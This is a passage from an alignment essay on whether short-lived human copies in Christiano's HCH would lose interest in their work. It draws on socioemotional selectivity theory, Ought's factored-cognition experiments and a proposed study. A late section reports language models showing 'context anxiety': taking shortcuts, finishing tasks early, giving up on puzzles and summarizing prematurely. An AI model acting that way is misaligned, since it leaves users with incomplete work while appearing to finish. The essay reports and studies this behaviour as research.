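| Knows the purpose? | Volunteered? | Cares about the project? | What the lemma might mean to him |
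|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Little, unless he enjoys checking proofs |
| Yes | No | No | A useful job that somebody else should have asked him about first |
| Yes | Yes | No | A promise to keep |
| No | Yes | Yes | A good deal, if he trusts that it belongs to the project |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps the best use of his last hour |

SST gives a fairly clear reason to expect less effort from the copy in the first row. It predicts more effort from the copy in the last row, because a goal that matters to him should gain priority as his time runs out. So a designer can't use the theory to predict whether copies in general would disengage, since that depends on the man and on what he knows.

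The designer also chooses whom to copy. A critic of *The Age of Em* writing for Econlib (2016) asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. The question matters even more for HCH, which needs only one person. But Christiano hopes that HCH will reflect a human's enlightened judgment, at least if that human is "suitably prudent and wise". Someone with hardly any personal life might cheerfully check lemmas for an hour and still be a poor judge of what a city's residents want from their trains.

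### With nobody to call

In the studies of social partners, people could choose to spend time with a relative, but a copy has only a workspace and can't visit one. Socioemotional selectivity theory concerns which goal takes priority when two compete, and a visit the copy can't make doesn't compete for his time the way a real invitation would.

Karnofsky's copy is in this position for most of the day, since refusing to work gets him nothing except the hotel. The dinner changes his incentives by offering him what SST suggests he would want most, on condition that he works first. But he might also rush the report to get to the restaurant. Dinner couldn't motivate a fifteen-minute copy, who wouldn't have time for it.

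But a copy can pursue some emotional goals alone. He can think about his daughter, remember a holiday, pray or sit quietly. He could write her a letter in the space meant for his answer, even if he doubted that anyone would deliver it. So being cut off removes the strongest competition for his attention, but not all of it.

These goals would also have to be fairly strong. The human studies found mostly modest shifts in what people would choose when free to do so. Someone who would rather talk to his sister than to an author may still finish his tax return before calling her.

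There is very little evidence about assigned work. Students who imagined a short future did a tedious task about as accurately as everyone else, but they may not have felt short of time. The workplace studies gave mixed results, and the workers in them all had jobs to go back to the next day.

The tree's results can get worse even if the copy doesn't give up completely. If thoughts of his daughter interrupt him every few minutes, he may read to the end and still miss the false step about equal groups. This makes the last premise easier to satisfy than it first appears, but the studies of time horizons contain no estimate of how often distraction would cause such a mistake.

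### What people have said about the humans in HCH

Alignment researchers who worry about the humans in HCH have mostly worried about what those humans might read. In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into passing on the same answer. Christiano replied that if such a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out and shouldn't expect a method to avoid it by magic. Others have suggested that moods could also spread, with one Hugh's sad reply making the next Hugh write sadly, or that strange surroundings could make a person more open to bad arguments.

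People who are less worried point out that there isn't much time for anything to go wrong. An hour with a page of ordinary text seems unlikely to change anyone's values, and a mathematical conjecture contains nothing upsetting. Some also argue that a good enough imitation of Hugh could do whatever Hugh could do. If he would eventually solve a problem himself, enough copies of him should be able to solve it too.

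The point about ordinary text is fair, but it doesn't cover what the copy already knows when he starts reading. He could be reading a harmless question about networks just after realizing that he has fifteen minutes to live.

Exact imitation doesn't help either. An exact copy does what Hugh would do in the copy's position, which he has never been in. If having little time left would change what Hugh wants, it will change what an exact copy wants in the same way. A less exact copy, trained only on how Hugh works on ordinary days, might keep working when the exact copy would stop.

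### The cost of coming to terms with it

Suppose a copy spends his first ten minutes absorbing what has happened to him and then works normally. Nobody has measured how long this would take, but the assumption shows how much the length of a copy's life matters. The table gives the number of copies needed to do 470 minutes of work, which is what one eight-hour copy could do in his remaining time.

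| Length of life | Share spent adjusting | Time left for work | Copies needed | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 5 minutes | 94 | 1,410 minutes |
| 1 hour | 17% | 50 minutes | 9.4 | 564 minutes |
| 8 hours | 2% | 470 minutes | 1 | 480 minutes |

The tree needs nearly three times as much running time with fifteen-minute lives as with eight-hour lives. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the work divides neatly into five-minute pieces. If a copy needs three minutes to read his question and two to write his reply, he has no time left to think.

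Longer lives make the problem almost disappear. If each of the 1.1 billion copies in cousin_it's tree lost ten minutes, they would lose about 21,000 years between them, but that is only 0.7% of their total time, because each copy has a whole day.

A new employee who is upset on Monday has usually settled down by Friday, but the billionth copy of Hugh is no more used to his situation than the first, because every copy starts from the same saved state with the same ten minutes ahead of him. Designers might avoid this problem by saving Hugh after he has come to terms with his situation.

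The figures would look different if SST's change of goals set in slowly, because a gradual loss of interest does the most harm in long lives, whereas a one-off adjustment does the most in short ones. A designer who gave copies eight hours to limit the harm from a one-off adjustment could be making a gradual loss of interest more likely.

### The same reaction everywhere

Suppose a manager asks three unrelated experts the same question and goes with the majority answer. If each expert has a 10% chance of losing interest and answering carelessly, the chance that at least two of them do so is only about 3%.

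Three copies of Hugh don't provide the same protection. If the 10% reflects our uncertainty about what kind of man Hugh is, either all three lose interest or none do, and the chance of a careless majority is still 10%. The digital people in *Digital People FAQ* gradually diverge as they have different experiences, but copies that last fifteen minutes have hardly any time to do so.

A small average effect in the human studies could also be a large effect in HCH, depending on who is copied. During the pandemic, about 11 more young Americans in every 100 chose a relative, and the other 89 chose as they would have anyway. A tree of copies of one of the 11 might consist almost entirely of people whose priorities have changed, while a tree made from one of the 89 might hardly be affected.

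The copies receive different subquestions, which would produce some variety. In the transit example, a copy considering how an elderly passenger would manage the stairs may stay interested, while one estimating interest rates may lose interest. The final recommendation would then combine careful answers about passengers with careless ones about debt. It could favor the design whose advantages are easier to care about, even though no copy intended this.

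### Less work and slanted work

The simplest result of disengagement is that a copy does less work. He might leave the page blank or report no progress, and the Hugh above him would at least know that the question still needed an answer. A copy who has lost interest might also pass his question unchanged to another copy. The next copy would have the same motive to pass it on, which could produce the endless tower that Vaniver described.

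Slanted work is harder to notice. The copy with the lemma might write that the proof looks fine because he would rather spend his hour in peace than look for an error. He might also want to be kind, since the person waiting for his reply is another Hugh with little time left, and he knows how that feels. A reassuring answer is easy to give and might comfort the only person he can reach.

Small slants in the same direction can add up to a large one. Suppose ten copies pass an estimate of a transit system's cost up the tree, and each lowers the figure he receives by 5% to make it more comforting. A true cost of $10 billion would reach the top as about $6 billion. If the copies had instead made random 5% errors in both directions, many of the errors would have canceled out.

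SST gives less support to the worry about reassuring answers than to the worry about lost effort. The first worry relies mainly on the positivity effect, and experiments that tried to produce this effect by having young people imagine a short future have had mixed results. Those experiments also measured which pictures people noticed or remembered, and a person can remember fewer unpleasant pictures without becoming more willing to approve a faulty proof.

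## Keeping a short-lived copy engaged, and how to test it

A copy might do poor work simply because doing anything useful in fifteen minutes with one piece of a problem is hard. Living people have tried working this way, and their experience suggests how much trouble a designer should expect even from workers who aren't about to end.

### People working in short, isolated stints

Between 2018 and 2020 Ought studied "factored cognition", solving a hard problem by splitting it into pieces that people can handle without knowing the whole. In its first group sessions, seven to ten people met online for an hour about once a week (Ought, 2018). They mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A program called Mosaic showed each person one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

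Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought concluded that the 90-second limit caused "frantic action" and might make the problems harder than necessary. It became more hopeful about limiting how much people could read and write, rather than their time, for example to 400 characters per workspace.

Ought also ran a relay based on a game proposed by the programmer Buck Shlegeris (bshlgrs, 2017). Each player worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes for the next player. Shlegeris didn't expect to make much progress on the sample puzzle in ten minutes, but was 75% confident of solving it in five hours. In Ought's version, 98 people signed up. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four of the puzzles. Each puzzle got only about 70 minutes of work on average, so some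 chains of players probably ended too soon.

One player later recalled feeling a lot of pressure and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read the earlier notes. In the longest chain, a mistake in a single line of code was still there after 41 players. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts to learn to leave the next player in a better position instead of getting as far as they could themselves. A copy wouldn't get several attempts, but Hugh could practice before anyone copies him.

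In 2019 Ought switched from answering questions to judging other people's answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who can read at most 650 characters and must decide which of two experts is honest about a music review. The judge can ask up to six questions, and each goes to a different judge, who chooses between two answers in the same way. One of the resulting trees of questions ran for more than two months without reaching a final answer, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments.

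Even skilled participants made mistakes, so Ought planned to give the same piece to several people and let them vote. Voting would help less if the voters were all copies of one man. In a later experiment by Ought (2020), each participant judged a single step of an argument. Together they could tell some true claims from false ones, whereas people who saw only the claim did no better than chance. But the participants judging steps disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined their judgments.

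None of these experiments measured how a short future affects motivation. The participants went home afterward, and a 90-second turn was followed by another. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, confirmed that the early participants knew the research background, so they had a reason to care, which a copy might lack. The experiments do show that willing people with ordinary futures hurry, miss errors and run out of time when they work in short stints. Sloppy answers from a tree of copies therefore wouldn't be evidence that the copies had lost interest.

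### More time, or a life afterward

If copies did lose interest, extending their lives from fifteen minutes to a day would hardly help, because they would still see their futures as short. Many of the women with metastatic breast cancer had already lived with it for years, and their goals still differed from those of healthy women. A longer life would give a copy more time to work after the initial shock, but training a model on that work would mean recording a whole day for each example instead of a few minutes.

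A longer life needn't mean a bigger task, though. Under Ought's character limit, a copy could have all day to think about a few sentences. That would relieve the time pressure that bothered Ought's participants without showing him any more of the problem.

Letting the copy live on after his work would do more to change how he sees his future. The best evidence is that older people's unusually strong preference for familiar partners disappeared when they imagined having 20 extra years. But fifty years of retirement is about 18,000 times as long as one day of work. For the 1.1 billion copies in cousin_it's tree, that adds up to 55 billion years of life. Running retired copies slowly would postpone much of the computing, but each year of experience would still require about as much of it. Karnofsky adds that spouses and other close contacts would probably need to arrange their copying so that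 the copies could retire together. Hugh's family might therefore have to be copied into the machine too.

Fewer copies would be needed if each one answered many questions. If each copy answered a thousand one-day questions in turn, 1.1 million copies could do the work of the whole tree, and each would live for nearly three years. The total computing would stay the same, but the copies would remember earlier questions, so their work would no longer be isolated, and the tree would take much longer to finish.

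A designer could also promise a retirement and not provide it. That would be cruel, and it would stop working if Hugh found out before anyone copied him again, because every later copy would remember that the promise was false.

### A reason to care about the answer

Telling the copy what his answer is for addresses a different premise, that the subquestion means nothing to him. There is only weak evidence that this would keep him working. Researchers disagree about whether benefiting later generations counts as an emotionally meaningful goal, and American workers who imagined their contracts running out became less willing to help a colleague.

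It also conflicts with the reason for splitting the problem up. HCH is useful partly because nobody in it has to understand the whole question, and small, self-contained pieces of work are easier to check and imitate. Explanations also take up room. Suppose a workspace holds 400 characters and a typical question takes 80. If each copy received the ten questions above his own, as Vaniver suggested, those alone would take 800 characters.

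Knowing the purpose of a task could also bias a copy's answer. A copy who knows that ten hospitals depend on a lemma may hope its proof is sound, while one who sees only the proof has no such reason to prefer either result.

Designers could avoid most of the space problem by telling Hugh about the project before copying him. Every copy would then remember what the project was for and who would benefit, and the workspace would need to contain only the subquestion. The designers would have to save a new version of Hugh for each project, but this would take few resources compared with running the tree. A copy still wouldn't know how his subquestion fitted into the project, and he might still be biased.

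Choosing a volunteer who already cares about the project addresses the same premise. Some dying scholars kept working on the problems they had spent their lives on, though we don't know how many others stopped. Karnofsky suggests that a company making temporary copies could require a consultation first, so that volunteers imagine the copy's side of the conversation before they agree. But an enthusiast may be too easy on his own project, and HCH relies on one person's judgment.

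### Personal matters first

The remaining measure, time for personal matters, is meant to weaken the goals that compete with the work. A copy has less unfinished business than a dying man, because the original can still pay the bills and look after his daughter. But the copy may still want to say goodbye. If Hugh writes his goodbye letters before anyone copies him, that takes one hour in total, instead of an hour in each of 1.1 billion lives.

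But this could backfire, because an hour of farewells just before work might make Hugh feel short of time, and every copy would start in that frame of mind. Barber and colleagues tried to create the same feeling with a brief writing task. Letting him sleep before the scan might help, but nobody has tested whether that or the letters would make any difference.

### An experiment

These measures would be worth much expense only if a short future reduces a copy's work. To find out whether it does, researchers could hire 500 people to check short mathematical proofs online for an hour a week, in small teams that get to know each other. In the fourth week, a computer would randomly pick half of them to learn that this was their last session, while the others would learn that they had four more. The researchers would also ask a random half of each group to imagine being a copy who will end when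 the hour is up, and the rest to imagine being a copy who will finish the hour and then live for fifty years. Everyone would get the same total pay, so nobody would have to work hard to be kept on.

Each person would then receive twelve proofs, half of them containing a false step like the one about equal groups. At any point they could press a button to stop and spend the rest of the hour writing a letter to a loved one, which the researchers would deliver. A second button would let them stop and watch videos instead. The second button is needed because a bored person might press either one, whereas SST specifically predicts more letters.

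The researchers would measure how long people worked and how many of the twelve proofs they judged correctly. Any proof a person didn't reach would count as misjudged. Otherwise, if the least interested people left early, the accuracy of those who stayed would hide the effect of their leaving.

These results would support the claim that a short future causes disengagement:

- People with a short future stop to write letters more often than the others, but don't watch more videos.
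- People with a short future keep working for as long as the others but miss more false steps.

If 15% of people with a long future stopped to write and 25% of those with a short one did, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If both groups worked equally long and well even though one felt shorter of time, that would count against the claim. If both stopped to write at the same rate, about 15%, the result would rule out an increase of more than about six percentage points. But if the instructions didn't make anyone feel short of time, as seems to have happened in Kennedy and Mather's experiments, the result wouldn't count for or against the claim. To check this, the researchers could give the same instructions to a separate group and immediately ask them how much time they felt they had.

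People who imagine their own end might act the way they think a dying person should, and people who lose a weekly job haven't lost very much. If both endings had the same effect, neither weakness would easily explain it. A negative result would be only mildly reassuring about a real copy, who would have far more to lose than anyone in the study.

### Language models near a limit

In practice, a language model would probably do the work of most of the copies. A model has no family to write to, but some models work differently when they seem to be running out of room in their context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The window is measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

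In September 2025 Cognition announced that it had rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because of how the model managed its own context window. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) summarizes Cognition's report as saying that the model tracked its context length and summarized aggressively near the end. According to *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, it also took shortcuts and finished tasks early, while consistently underestimating how many tokens it had left. Cognition's fix was to enable a million-token window. This resembles giving a copy a longer life, since the task stayed the same and only the apparent limit changed.

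Engineers call this behavior "context anxiety". *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, using only versions that fit within the models' limits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up while writing that the task was too long in 73% of its failures, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when a model expressed this worry.

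A model might write that a task is too long because it is already struggling, so the worry may not cause the whole difference. Igbinedion and colleagues therefore trained another model on successful solutions that contained no such worry. On puzzles with five disks, a size it hadn't trained on, the rate of detected worry fell from 0.28 to 0.12, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. That accuracy gain is only two more puzzles out of 30, but on a simple version of a different puzzle, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy rose from 3% to 30%. These results suggest that giving up early is at least partly a habit that training can change.

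Anthropic reports that it dealt with Sonnet 4.5 stopping early by clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent with notes from the previous one, much like Ought's relay. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the behavior was gone in the next model the company tried, Claude Opus 4.5, and that the fresh starts had become "dead weight".

But models still differ in this respect. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) warned four models that were nearing a 64,000-token limit. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and gave an answer, while the other three mostly summarized their earlier work to make room and carried on. Wrapping up can be sensible when the limit is real.

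Summarizing early is harder to justify. The researchers had told the models to consider it only once the context window was 85% full. When they removed that instruction, Opus 5.5 typically started summarizing with only 16% of a 128,000-token window in use, and Kimi K3 with 29%. Devoto and colleagues suggest that some models, possibly including Kimi K3, learn this from penalties for long answers during training.

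A model can do less work without doing it worse. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models wrote less when the researchers told them to hurry. Their accuracy barely changed on two easy tests and rose for five of six models on a hard science test. Models may also fail to notice that time is short. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiated a job offer against a clock and often did much better when each turn included the time left. A designer who doesn't want a model to rush could therefore start by not telling it how much time is left.

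### Imitation and motive

None of this behavior is much like what SST describes. The models stopped early or shortened their notes, but they didn't turn to anything emotionally meaningful instead. Bad estimates of length and penalties during training could explain this behavior without any feeling about the end.

A closer test would have a model play a man with six months to live and choose among the relative, the new acquaintance and the author. Nobody seems to have published one. The nearest work is probably *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave models choices between sooner and later rewards and measured how far prompts could shift their preferences toward the present or the future.

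A current model playing the dying man would probably choose the relative. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played adults from the United States and South Korea and reproduced known personality differences between the two countries, although the older GPT-3.5 didn't. Models learn from human writing, which includes stories in which dying people call their families and very likely includes Carstensen's own papers. The choice would therefore reflect how people write about dying, and we couldn't conclude from it that the model wanted to see anyone.

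To test whether the ending itself gives the model a motive, researchers could keep the ending the same and change the character. Suppose the character has an hour left. If the model is imitating, it should turn to its daughter when it plays a father and keep working when it plays a calculating machine. If the ending gives it a motive, it should behave similarly in both roles, even when that lowers its score on a task it was trained to do well.

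The difference may not matter to whoever receives the answer, since a model that convincingly plays a distracted father could miss the same false step he would. But imitation is easier to prevent. A model trained on records of Hugh's ordinary working days has no examples of Hugh near death to copy, so the designer would mainly need to avoid telling it that it is a man with fifteen minutes to live.
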